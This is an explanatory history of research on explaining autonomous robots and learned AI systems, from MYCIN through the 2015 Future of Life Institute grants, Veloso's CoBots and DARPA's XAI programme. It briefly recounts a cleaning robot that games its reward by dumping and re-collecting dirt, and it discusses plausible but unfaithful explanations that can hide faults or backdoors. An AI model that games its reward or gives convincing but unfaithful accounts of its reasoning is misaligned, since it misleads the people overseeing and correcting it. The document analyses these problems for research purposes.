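# Explanation and transparency of autonomous systems before mechanistic interpretability

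## Opaque machines and the demand for explanations in 2015

Research on explanation and transparency in artificial intelligence aims to let people find out why a system produced a given output or took a given action. It goes back to the 1970s, when researchers built medical advice programs that could explain how they reached their conclusions. Interest returned in the mid-2010s because the best systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and playing video games had learned from data, and even the people who built them could not say in any detail how they worked. Engineers were also building more autonomous systems, such as delivery robots and autopilots, which sense their surroundings and choose actions without a person directing each step. Roboticists, computer-vision researchers and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up the problem with quite different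 ideas of what an explanation is for. Many researchers who worry about the safety of advanced AI later put their hopes in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computation that a trained network performs.

### What a neural network is, and why nobody can read one

A neural network is a large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. If the input is a photograph, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel, and the second might hold a thousand scores, one for each kind of object the picture could show. In between sit layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes

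a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number and f might be, for instance, the function that replaces any negative total with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. A large positive weight pushes the activation up when its input is high, a negative weight pushes it down, and a weight near zero more or less cuts the connection.

The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them without anyone choosing their values by hand. The program runs the network on an example whose right answer it has and measures the error, the distance between the network's output and that answer. Calculus then gives, for each weight, how much the error would grow or shrink if that weight rose slightly. The list of these amounts is the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process many times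 with more examples. A typical deep-learning system of 2015 ("deep" means that the network has many layers) could have hundreds of millions of weights and learn from hundreds of millions of labelled examples.

A robot or a game-playing program usually has no list of right answers to copy, but it can learn by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation. The policy can be a neural network that takes the situation as numbers and outputs a score for each possible action.

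A system can also score well on its designers' measure by doing something they never wanted. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, which would sound like hard work to someone in the next room.

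Anyone who has the file can print every weight in a network, but the printout does not explain what the network does. In an ordinary program, somebody wrote each line for a purpose that another programmer can follow, such as switching off the heater if the temperature passes 90 degrees. Nobody chose a weight of 0.0137 between two units for a purpose. Training produced that value because it reduced the error, and its effect depends on millions of other weights. Many units also become active for inputs that have nothing obvious in common, so examining them one at a time explains little. The difficulty remains after ten years of progress. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) still describes engineers as designing the rules of training and not the particular behaviours that result.

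A trained neural network has no if-then rules to print as an explanation of its output, unlike MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. MYCIN worked through rules taken from experts and kept a record of every rule it tried. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could type WHY to see an English version of the rule behind the program's latest question, or HOW to see the rules behind an earlier conclusion.

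### The 2015 grant programme

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter based on an early version of the paper by Russell and colleagues called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and eventually received more than 8,000 signatures. The entrepreneur Elon Musk then pledged 10 million dollars for such research, and the institute set aside about 6 million of it for a first round of grants.

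The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) grouped its computer science examples under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means making sure that the specification is the right one. Security covers manipulation by outsiders. Control covers what people can still do once the system is running, or, in the words of Russell and colleagues, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Transparency was not among the examples, but the organisers called their list very incomplete and welcomed work on near-term problems if the solutions looked like first steps toward solving long-term ones.

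Nearly 300 teams applied. On July 1, 2015, Tegmark announced 37 winners, who would receive about 7 million dollars over three years (*And the winners are…*, 2015). The Future of Life Institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives 6.5 million. Musk paid for most of it. The rest, 1,186,000 dollars, came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had followed the review closely and concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel.

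The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists grants for a wide mix of projects. The largest, 1.5 million dollars, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. Other teams planned to study how machines could learn human preferences, how AI traders might destabilise financial markets, and how to keep weapons under human control. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and a past president of the main professional association for AI researchers, received 200,000 dollars for a project on explanation.

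Veloso's summary, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, covers autopilots, medical assistants, networked household devices and mobile service robots. Veloso wanted such systems to provide transparency about their "representations, interpretations, choices, and decisions, in summary, their internal state". People would be able to ask a robot why it had done or recommended something, then make any corrections needed. While a robot works, it logs what its sensors detect and what its software does. Veloso's team planned to develop data-mining methods to turn those logs into explanations, using its knowledge of the robot's design and allowing for uncertainty in what the robot had sensed. The team would try this on small drones and on the CoBots, robots that ran errands in a university building.

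Open Philanthropy counted Veloso's project, on a robot that reports on its errands, as safety research for two reasons. First, people may no longer understand the internal processes behind AI systems' outputs as the systems become more capable, and checking their reasoning will matter more as they take on larger roles in society. Second, researchers whose aim is capability may not work on this unless somebody pays them to. Open Philanthropy named the project as its example of work on transparency, a direction it found promising "though with low confidence".

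The programme's own documents suggest two further reasons for wanting explanations. First, a person who cannot tell why a robot went wrong will have a hard time knowing what to change, so explanation serves what the organisers called control. Second, some systems learn their values from human behaviour, and people need to check them before relying on them. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer list of topics that grew out of the same effort, says people can do this by inspecting what a system has learned or by testing it in simulated situations. It argues that simulation is weak because values such as courage and love are complicated features of the world that a simulation may fail to capture. That leaves inspection, but the survey warns that people may not be able to inspect values learned from examples.

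These arguments fit the funded project only in part. Open Philanthropy was worried about systems whose internal processes people can no longer follow. The CoBots were less opaque than that, since engineers had designed them to navigate by matching the walls they detected to a map of the building. People could not tell what the robots had been doing because, as Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, they spent long periods out of sight and all their internal workings were numerical. Putting logs into English solves that problem, but it does not obviously help with a deep learning network whose numbers its own designers cannot interpret. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps because some strong applicants had withdrawn.

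In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff wrote that they had become more concerned about proposals that nominally address safety while the researchers continue work they would have done anyway. They did not name the projects. They also thought that the attention around the grants might have contributed to DARPA's new programme on explainable AI, though they had no specific evidence of a link.

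### Four things called transparency

Part of the difficulty was that "transparency" meant several things. Kumar gives the example of a patient who wants to know why their doctor's AI system recommended one medication over another. If the system is a neural network that takes in the patient's records, there are at least four kinds of answer.

One kind of explanation is an account in words, such as "This drug is safer for people with weak kidneys." Veloso had this kind in mind, and it is the only one that most patients could use without help.

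Someone could instead score each entry in the record by how much it contributed to the recommendation. The kidney test might get a high score, age a lower one and postcode a score near zero. Researchers call these scores attributions. They show the doctor which inputs mattered, but not what the network did with them.

A third approach is to examine the parts of the network and work out what they represent. One unit might become active whenever a record suggests kidney disease. That would be worth knowing, but it would not by itself show that the unit affected the network's output for this patient.

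The most demanding kind of explanation describes the full computation. It identifies the internal quantities the network computed from the patient's record and shows how the network combined them to reach its recommendation, in enough detail that a person could predict what it would do with a different patient. A printout of the weights contains all this information, but in a form people can't understand, so someone has to translate it.

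Researchers could use the same word for any of these, and for other things. The Future of Life Institute's later map of safety research has separate entries for the transparency of "whiteboxes", the interpretability of "blackboxes", visualisation and detailed audit trails.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whichever kind of answer people want, they can get one that sounds right but is wrong. Suppose a guest arrives an hour late for dinner and blames the traffic. Traffic was bad that evening, and the host believes the explanation, but the guest had lost track of time and left the office an hour late. The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it does not reflect how the outcome came about. The difference matters in practice because the guest will be late again if the host only suggests another route for next time.

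MYCIN printed the same rules that it used, so a doctor who read its explanation was reading a step of the actual reasoning. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that many explanations were still poor because the program lacked background knowledge. It could show a rule but not the medical reason why the rule held. The developers also list five purposes for explanation (understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion), and one printout could serve them all.

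That convenience disappears with a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training for a model that was not built to be understood. Nothing guarantees that the explanation agrees with what the model computed, so it can persuade people without helping them understand anything. Veloso's summary asks for systems that are safe and also "accepted and trusted by humans", as if explanation would deliver both. A plausible explanation is enough to win trust, but if it is unfaithful and the robot has a fault, it leads people to trust a machine they ought to be correcting.

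The groups that worked on the problem after 2015 differ on three questions: whether an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, whether people who receive it judge the system better than people who do not, and whether it can reveal an unknown fault, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in training that makes a model misbehave). A good answer to one does not settle the others. A printed list of the weights is perfectly faithful but helps nobody, and a simple explanation in words may help a visitor find the right office but miss the backdoor.

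## The view that a robot should tell people what it did and why

Veloso's CoBots carried messages and packages between offices and escorted visitors to meetings, and by January 2017 they had driven more than 1,200 kilometres. A CoBot has no hands, so it asks people nearby to press the elevator buttons. Someone who helps it or waits for its delivery sees only a moment of the journey. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists questions these people might ask the robot, including "What happened by the elevator?", "Did you successfully escort Eric?" and "Why are you late?"

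Much of what people want to know about a robot's actions is in its log, where even its developers have to search for it. Veloso's group therefore wanted robots that share a building with people to answer them in their own language. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) named this process after visualization, because a program puts the robot's experience into words instead of drawing it. People want different things from a report. A researcher tracing a fault wants every turn, an office worker wants to know why a package came late, and a person walking beside the robot may only want the distance.

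Speech does not carry far, so the group also tried lights. Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso designed three light animations for a CoBot and tested them online in nine scenarios. The results suggested that lights help people work out from a distance what the robot is doing when they have little other information. A light can show that something is blocking the robot, but the robot needs sentences to describe a whole trip.

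### From a route to a narration

Rosenthal and colleagues' method starts from the robot's map. Each location is a point with coordinates, a building and a floor, and each line between two points has a distance and a travel time. The map also includes the names people use, such as office 7416, the kitchen or the elevator, and lists which points belong to each corridor and bridge. When the robot gets an errand, its planner returns a start, a finish and the straight stretches between them.

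A program could simply read this plan out. One such narration begins "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left", which is correct but not what most people in the building would ask for. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore gave the program three settings. Abstraction chooses the vocabulary, on four levels that run from map coordinates to landmarks. Locality chooses the part of the route, which can be all of it, one building or floor, or the surroundings of one landmark. Specificity chooses how much detail to give. For a narration of the whole route, abstraction and specificity together determine the content:

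| | Level 1: coordinates | Level 2: distances, angles and times | Level 3: turns | Level 4: landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General picture | Start and finish points | Total distance and time | Total distance and time | First and last landmark |
| Summary | Start and finish points on each floor | Distance and time on each floor | Distance and angles on each floor | First and last landmark on each floor |
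| Detailed narrative | Start and finish points, with a time for each stretch | Angle of each turn, with distance and time for each stretch | Left or right at each turn, with distance for each stretch | Every landmark on the way |

The program itself has seven lines. Rosenthal and colleagues demonstrate it on a trip from office 3201, on the third floor, to office 7416, on the seventh, for a researcher who wants the full story in terms of landmarks:

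1. Read the three settings. Here they are level 4, the whole route and a detailed narrative.
2. Choose the vocabulary. Level 4 calls for room numbers, room types, corridors and bridges.
3. Label the route from the map. The first point becomes office 3201, the points leading to the elevator become the 3200 corridor, and so on.
4. Keep the part of the route that the person asked about. In this case the program keeps everything.
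5. Divide the route into segments. The program merges neighbouring points that share a label, which leaves seven segments.
6. Fill in a sentence template for each segment. The team wrote the templates by hand, with a gap for the landmark and a choice of verbs so that the robot does not repeat itself.
7. Join the sentences with "then".

The result begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues through the elevator, the seventh-floor bridge, the kitchen and the 7400 corridor to office 7416.

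A person who walked with the robot on the seventh floor might only want to know how far they had come. For that person, the settings are level 2, the seventh floor and a general picture. The program uses distances and times instead of landmarks, leaves out the third floor, treats the rest of the route as a single segment and fills in one template: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

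Anyone can trace each phrase in these narrations to a point on the map or a number in the route, so a narration is as accurate as the route given to the program. The program uses the same procedure for planned and driven routes. If someone enters the planned route and a blocked corridor then forces a detour, the robot will describe the planned route instead of the one it drove.

To test the program, Rosenthal and colleagues generated 24 random routes, half on a single floor and half across several. The settings allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, so each route yielded 36 narrations, or 864 in all. Depending on the level of abstraction, detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, summaries 14 to 21, and general pictures 10 to 18. Summaries were almost as short as general pictures because the program writes only one phrase per floor in a summary, and on a single-floor route the two are identical.

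These counts show that the settings change the output, but they do not measure whether anyone understood the robot better. The team did not set out to measure that, since it considered the need for such narrations well documented. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to measuring understanding. Participants saw a picture of a robot, some objects and three exit doors, and read the robot's plan, which grew by one action at each step. After each step, they guessed which of three goals the robot was pursuing or said they did not know. The experimenters compared three strategies for communicating the plan. A strategy does well if people can work out the goal from it, regardless of sentence length.

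### Matching the narration to the question

People in an office corridor will not phrase a request to a robot as settings such as "level 4, global, detailed narrative". Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues therefore trained a program to work out the settings from an ordinary request (*Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, 2016). The grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of this work.

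The team recruited 100 people online and asked them to imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office. On each page of the survey, participants were given something to find out, such as a thorough account of the path, and wrote down how they would ask for it. They then read a sample answer and wrote a second request for the opposite, such as a briefer account. Each person did this 12 times, which produced 24 requests per person and 2,400 in total. Because the purpose of each request was set in advance, the team could automatically give it one of six labels: high or low on each of the three settings. A simple statistical classifier that uses the words in a request picked the right label 73 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing.

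A person can then adjust the robot's account through a series of requests. In the team's demonstration, the user first asks exactly how the robot got there and receives a detailed account. The user next asks only about the open area, and the robot narrows its account to that area's surroundings. Finally, the user asks the robot to rephrase this in terms of what it computed, and it switches to map coordinates.

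Live conversation was harder than the survey. Seven participants, who had first heard an explanation of the three settings, asked for 84 revisions. The classifier identified the intended change in 46 of them (55 percent). Perera and colleagues report a success rate of 64 percent because they add 8 cases where the classifier chose a different label but the participant was satisfied anyway. That figure is generous, since it also counts 8 cases where the label was right but the participant said the new narration did not match. Participants reported a full match in 40 of the 84 exchanges, slightly less than half. They judged only whether they got the kind of account they had asked for, so they could be satisfied with an account that was wrong.

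### Answering "why"

None of the 36 settings lets the robot answer "Why are you late?" Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, calls "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" a description, which becomes an explanation when the robot adds that this was the shortest path. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, likewise objected that the CoBot narrations used a labelled map and did not explain the robot's reasoning.

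The WHY program takes its explanations from the numbers that the robot uses to decide. It works with a navigation system that has no map and picks one small movement at a time. Some decisions follow from fixed rules, such as heading for the target when nothing is in the way. For the rest, a set of small procedures called Advisors each score every available movement from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the movement with the highest total. Each Advisor stands for one reason. Greedy favours getting close to the target, ElbowRoom favours keeping away from obstacles, Convey favours spots that past routes have often crossed, and Explorer favours unfamiliar places. In the paper's worked example four Advisors score four movements, and the fourth, a long move forward, wins:

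| Advisor | Movement 1 | Movement 2 | Movement 3 | Move forward | Support for moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Explorer | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The last column corrects for the fact that some Advisors give high scores to nearly everything. It is

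t = (c − m) / s

where c is the Advisor's score for the chosen movement, m is the average of its scores for all the movements and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. The program turns t into words. Above 0.75 the robot "wants" something, below −0.75 it "doesn't want" it, and the program leaves out everything in between. In this case the robot admits that it does not want to go somewhere it has already been, but says that it decided to "move forward a lot because I want to get close to our target".

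The robot uses the same scores to answer two more questions. In this case the Advisors disagree and the winning total is only slightly ahead, so when asked how sure it is, the robot replies that it is not sure because its reasons conflict. When asked why it did not do something else, it names the Advisors whose scores most clearly distinguished the two movements.

This is much closer to a faithful explanation than a route narration is, because the sentence comes from the scores that produced the movement. It gives the most distinctive reason for the decision, but the filter can drop another reason that was needed to settle it. ElbowRoom is left out of the explanation because it scored movements 2 and 3 nearly as high as moving forward. Without its scores, though, moving forward and movement 3 would have tied at 12 points each, and the robot would have chosen between them at random.

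Korpan and colleagues tested the program in simulation on trips to 230 destinations. It produced each explanation in less than 3 milliseconds, and a readability formula rated the language at about a sixth-grade level. The Advisors disagreed strongly in two thirds of the decisions they made together, so plain expressions of doubt would have been common. The team chose the cut-off points for the phrases by examining thousands of decisions, and left tests with people for future work.

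WHY requires a controller that is already made of reasons that can be named. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) wanted a method that would work for several kinds of controller, including neural networks, so they explained the robot's policy by observing what the robot did in many situations.

Programmers first mark the functions in the robot's code that carry out actions and the variables that describe the situation. As the robot runs, the system logs each marked action with the values of the marked variables. It uses these logs to build a model of the robot's behaviour, which records the states the robot has been in, the actions it took there and the states that followed. The programmers also supply a list of predicates, which are yes/no tests with an English phrase attached, such as "a part is on the belt" or "the camera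 is free".

Suppose a factory worker asks an inspection robot, "When do you inspect a part?" The system collects the states in which the robot inspected something and looks for a short combination of predicates that is true in those states and false in the others. It might answer, "I inspect when a part is on the belt and the camera is free." If the worker asks, "What do you do when the camera is busy?", the system finds the states that fit that description and reports what the robot usually does in them. If the worker asks, "Why didn't you inspect that part?", the system compares the state at that moment with the states where the robot does inspect, and reports the difference, which in this case is that the camera was busy.

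Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system in three domains. A delivery robot in a simulated grid had learned its policy as a table of values for each state and action. A deep neural network had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. A parts-inspection robot ran on conditional logic written by a programmer. The same three questions worked for all three, and Hayes and Shah present the answers as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults.

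The method is general because it treats the controller as a black box and relies on a log of its behaviour. Its answers therefore summarise patterns in the log, which may not be what caused the behaviour. Suppose that a robot has learned to stop for dark patches on the floor, and that in every logged run those patches were people's shadows. If the programmers supplied a predicate for "a person is near" but none for dark patches, the robot will explain that it stops when a person is near. Every logged run supports that explanation, but it will be wrong when somebody stands in the robot's way under diffuse light and casts no distinct shadow. A worker could discover the mistake by watching the robot, but not by asking it more questions, because it has no predicate for dark patches.

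### Explaining to a particular listener

People usually ask a robot "why" when it has done something they didn't expect. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti et al., 2017) builds its account of explanation on this. A robot that plans has a model of its task, which covers the relevant facts, the actions it can take, what each action achieves, and the time or other resources each action uses. The user has a mental model of how the robot works and what it will do. If the two models differ, a plan that is best in the robot's model can look foolish in the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one there too, and the robot looks for the smallest such set.

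*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) gives the example of a robot that is asked for a cold fizzy drink and heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user believes there is a cold drink in the refrigerator, so the robot's plan makes no sense to them. The robot first corrects this belief by saying, "Your younger brother drank it this morning." That rules out the refrigerator, but the plan still looks wrong because drinks in the pantry are warm. The robot adds that it will pour the drink into a cup with ice. With these corrected beliefs, the user can see that going to the pantry is the best way to get a cold drink, so the robot can stop explaining. It does not need to mention its battery or the width of the doorway, because correcting the user's beliefs about those would not change which plan looks best.

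This gives the robot a principled way to decide how much to say, which the CoBots left to a setting. But the robot needs a model of what the user believes, and if that model is wrong, it will correct a belief the user does not hold. The robot also assumes that its own model of the world is correct. If the user put a new bottle in the refrigerator at noon, the user is right and the robot's explanation is false. The user can object, and the robot might learn from the objection, which is the kind of correction Veloso had in mind in the grant summary. But Sakai and Nagai observe that people commonly assume that a robot will not lie and that its knowledge is correct, so users may well accept the false explanation. The method also requires a planner with explicit facts and costs, and a neural network that maps camera images to movements has no list of beliefs to compare with the user's.

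Ehsan and colleagues (2018), in *Rationalization*, took a different approach that needs no access to the machine's reasons. They recorded people explaining their moves aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They then trained a neural network of the kind used for translation to turn a game situation and a move into the sort of remark a person would make. When an AI system played the game, this network supplied the commentary. They wanted quick, natural reasons that would satisfy an onlooker, and they accepted that these need not reflect how the system had chosen its move.

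Such an explanation is designed to sound plausible, but nothing ensures that it matches how the system chose its move. That may be acceptable for a companion in a game, but it makes the explanation a poor way to find faults. The network learned from people who had sensible reasons for their moves, so it will produce a sensible reason even when the system's actual reason was foolish. For example, the frog may hop left because of a quirk in the training, and the commentary will still mention the approaching truck.

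Sakai and Nagai illustrate the strong pull towards plausible explanations with an imagined medical program that diagnoses influenza and gives a scraped knee as its reason. They point out that no rational adult would find this convincing, even if the knee really was an important basis for the diagnosis. They conclude that such explanations help experts debug a model but do not amount to communication with a user. But for anyone deciding whether to trust the program, the scraped knee is the most useful thing it could report, because it shows that the program has learned something absurd. A system that gave "joint pain" as the reason instead would communicate better but hide the fault.

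### Components that nobody labelled

Every method described so far, except the Frogger commentary, depends on names that people supplied in advance. Someone labelled the kitchen on the CoBots' map, wrote a phrase for each Advisor and chose the predicates for the inspection robot. Such a system can describe only what its designers chose to log and name. That includes much of what happens in a hand-built system, but the parts of a learned component have no such names.

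Selvaraj's thesis, which Veloso and Rosenthal supervised, ran into this problem in practice. Labelling a new building by hand takes too long, so Selvaraj wanted the robot to do some of it. The test case was the floor number. A CoBot leaving an elevator does not know which floor it has reached and normally asks a person. Selvaraj trained a neural network to recognise the floor from a photograph taken outside the elevator, using three training pictures for each of six floors. It identified the floor correctly in all 30 pictures in a separate test set. All the pictures were taken at a similar time of day, which made the test easier.

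The robot could now state which floor it was on, but it had no rule or labelled map to cite as the reason. Selvaraj used a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels, to find the regions of the picture that had most influenced the network. A second network, trained to detect everyday objects, then named what was in those regions. The program kept the objects that it had also found in the same part of training photographs of that floor, and put them into a template. For one picture of the sixth floor, the robot explained that it was there "because I see pot at right bottom and sofa at right bottom".

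The words in the sentence come from the object detector, not from the floor network whose reason they appear to give. The heat map indicates that the pixels in the corner mattered to the floor network, and the object detector labels the object there a sofa. Nothing establishes that the floor network represents sofas, and it may have responded to an edge or a patch of colour. When Selvaraj combined several kinds of heat map for one picture, the region that remained was a glass door and the hallway behind it, and Selvaraj agreed that the door best distinguished that floor. The explanations in words mention chairs, sofas and pots, but never a door.

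The vocabulary caused other failures. The detector found no usable objects in the training pictures of the second floor, so the explanation for that floor was an empty list. It also found none in two of the test pictures from the seventh floor. In a picture taken outside an elevator, it reported an electric refrigerator. Selvaraj kept such labels out of the explanations with a hand-written list of words to ignore, although the project was meant to reduce labelling by hand.

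By then Veloso's group had itself moved towards learned systems. The closing slide of her 2017 talk lists explanations in deep learning and deep reinforcement learning as current work.

### Narrators built on language models

Large language models can write a fluent sentence about almost anything, so nobody has to do the tedious work of writing templates. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, built a narrator called RONAR for a one-armed household robot that puts cups in the sink, heats lunch in a microwave, hangs up hats and collects dirty clothes.

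Cameras and joint sensors produce far more data than a model can read, so RONAR keeps only the moments when the camera image changes a lot, the joints move a lot or the robot starts a new step of its task. For each moment, it writes separate summaries of the robot's surroundings, the state of its parts and its progress through its plan. A language model then turns the summaries into a narration, using what it has already told the user to avoid repetition. The user can choose between brief alerts, a plain account without numbers and a full account for debugging. These options are a coarser version of the CoBots' settings.

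Wang and colleagues tested whether the narration helped people, which the CoBot team had not done in 2016. They showed 24 participants recordings of the robot failing at the cup task and asked when and why each failure happened. Participants given RONAR's narration and a selection of pictures were about as accurate as those who watched plain video, and much faster. Adding all the raw sensor readings to the video did not make people more accurate, which supports the roboticists' original point about logs. The evidence covers only four failures by one robot in one home, all of which a human expert could identify and label from the recordings.

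Wang and colleagues write that their framework, RONAR, needs no engineered templates or symbolic models, but it still depends on its designers' choices. The summary of the plan draws on a sequence of steps that engineers named, such as looking for the cup and then picking it up. The method for selecting moments also limits what the language model can report. When RONAR kept only the changes from one step to the next, about 12 moments per run, it captured 57 percent of the failures in the data set. Using camera and joint movement as well, and keeping about 250 moments per run, raised this to 74 percent. For the remaining quarter, the language model would have to write its account without data from the moment of failure.

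In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) warn that language models tend to produce fluent text with no basis in the robot's internal state. They report that other groups have tried to prevent this by giving the model the robot's logs, its memories of past tasks or the tree of steps that controls it. Their own system uses the language model only for rewriting. A formal knowledge base, which stores facts about the robot's work and the rules for drawing conclusions from them, produces a narration that is correct but very hard to read. The language model then shortens and simplifies it.

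The team tried this on a task in which a robot and a person inspected trays of 12 metal computer-drive cases together. They recorded 18 runs and generated a comparison for each of the 153 possible pairs. According to one comparison, the first run took 28.20 units of time instead of 40.35, and the robot never had to ask the person to check its judgement, whereas in the second run it asked three times. At the most detailed level, the comparisons averaged 1,789 words when the knowledge base produced them and 132 when the language model did. A standard readability score rose from 48 to 85.

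This division of labour is sensible because the facts come from a source that people can check, but it depends on the rewriting not changing those facts. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used a weak test for this, comparing how often each word appeared in the two texts and ignoring word order. "The first run was faster than the second" and "The second run was faster than the first" contain the same words, so they would score as a perfect match.

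## DARPA's view that an explanation is good if it helps its user

Rosenthal and colleagues counted the words in the CoBots' narrations but did not test whether anyone understood them. In 2015 DARPA began planning a research programme on explainable AI (XAI). DARPA would consider an explanation successful if the person who received it understood the system, trusted it only when it deserved trust, and did their own job better.

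DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the end user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software picks out suspicious activity from large amounts of video and other data. Another is an operator who tests an autonomous vehicle and has to decide how to use it on future missions. Neither of them built the system or has time to study it.

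DARPA focused on the user partly because of the history of programs like MYCIN. Gunning and Aha argue in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation, and that those early systems fell short of what users needed. DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" to signal its interest in the psychology of the person receiving the explanation.

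David Gunning, the programme's first manager, briefed applicants the day after the call came out. The slides, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), show a user with six questions, which come down to these:

- What was the reason for this action?
- Why did the system reject the alternatives?
- In which situations does it do well?
- In which situations does it do badly?
- When is it safe to rely on it?
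- What can the user do to put a mistake right?

Korpan and colleagues' WHY program could answer the first two questions for a single movement. The next three questions are about decisions the system has not made yet, so a log of past trips is not enough to answer them. An operator may know that a drone flew around a hill because of the wind and still not know whether it can cope with snow. DARPA was least confident about the last question, which is how to correct an error. The slides pair it with the reply "I know why you erred", though a user who knows why the system erred may not know how to fix it, and they list correction under "extra credit".

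### Teams and test problems

Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and Gunning had told applicants to expect $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. At those rates, eleven teams would cost $35 million to $88 million over four years, compared with about $7 million for the Future of Life Institute's whole grant round. Gunning's progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), lists Veloso, who held one of the institute's grants, on the Carnegie Mellon team.

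A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed what psychologists know about explanation. DARPA also wanted the team to write a computational model that would predict how well a given explanation would work on people. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

DARPA set its teams two kinds of problem, data analysis and autonomy. In data analysis, a system learns to classify events in video, images and text. Gunning's example is a system that flags "two trucks performing a loading activity" and tells the analyst why. The analyst has to throw out false alarms, notice when the software's accuracy drifts, and judge whether each item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. In autonomy, a simulated drone or other agent learns a policy by reinforcement learning, then explains its behaviour in a review after the mission. The operator uses the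 review to decide which tasks to delegate next time. DARPA wanted explanations of decisions that matter to the operator, and had little interest in low-level motor control. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

The teams would choose their own test problems for the first 18 months. For the remaining 30 months, the evaluator would set the same problems for every team so that DARPA could compare their systems directly.

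### Three strategies for explaining a learned system

DARPA suggested three technical strategies. One, which it called deep explanation, modifies the neural network or trains a second network alongside it to produce explanations along with decisions. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, tried this on driving.

The team first trained a driving network whose attention could be displayed. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) describe a network that steers from camera images using an attention step, which gives each region of the image a weight. Kim and Canny then tested which of the highlighted regions influenced the steering and discarded the rest.

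In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) added written explanations. Their controller divides the view from the dashboard into a 12-by-20 grid and describes each region with 64 numbers. It multiplies each region's numbers by that region's attention weight and adds up the results, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. It predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from this sum.

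A second network writes the explanation. The team trained it on 77 hours of video of people driving, for which online workers, asked to imagine that they were driving instructors, had described each action and given a reason. This network receives the controller's predictions and has its own attention weights. To make it look where the controller looks, the team added a penalty during training:

D = α₁ log(α₁/β₁) + α₂ log(α₂/β₂) + … + α₂₄₀ log(α₂₄₀/β₂₄₀)

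Here α and β are the weights that the controller and the explanation network, respectively, give to a region. The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights match, and it grows when the explanation network gives little weight to a region that the controller weighted heavily. In one clip, the controller attended to the car in front. The network trained with the penalty generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. A version trained without it missed that car and generated the explanation that the vehicle was turning right.

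Human judges saw little difference overall. They rated 165 of 250 explanations correct with the penalty and 160 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. They rated 156 correct for a third version, which used the controller's attention weights directly. The judges were also rating whether a reason suited the scene, since nobody could tell them the controller's real reason. Matching attention makes the two networks focus on the same part of the scene, but they may still use different information from it, as with Selvaraj's sofa.

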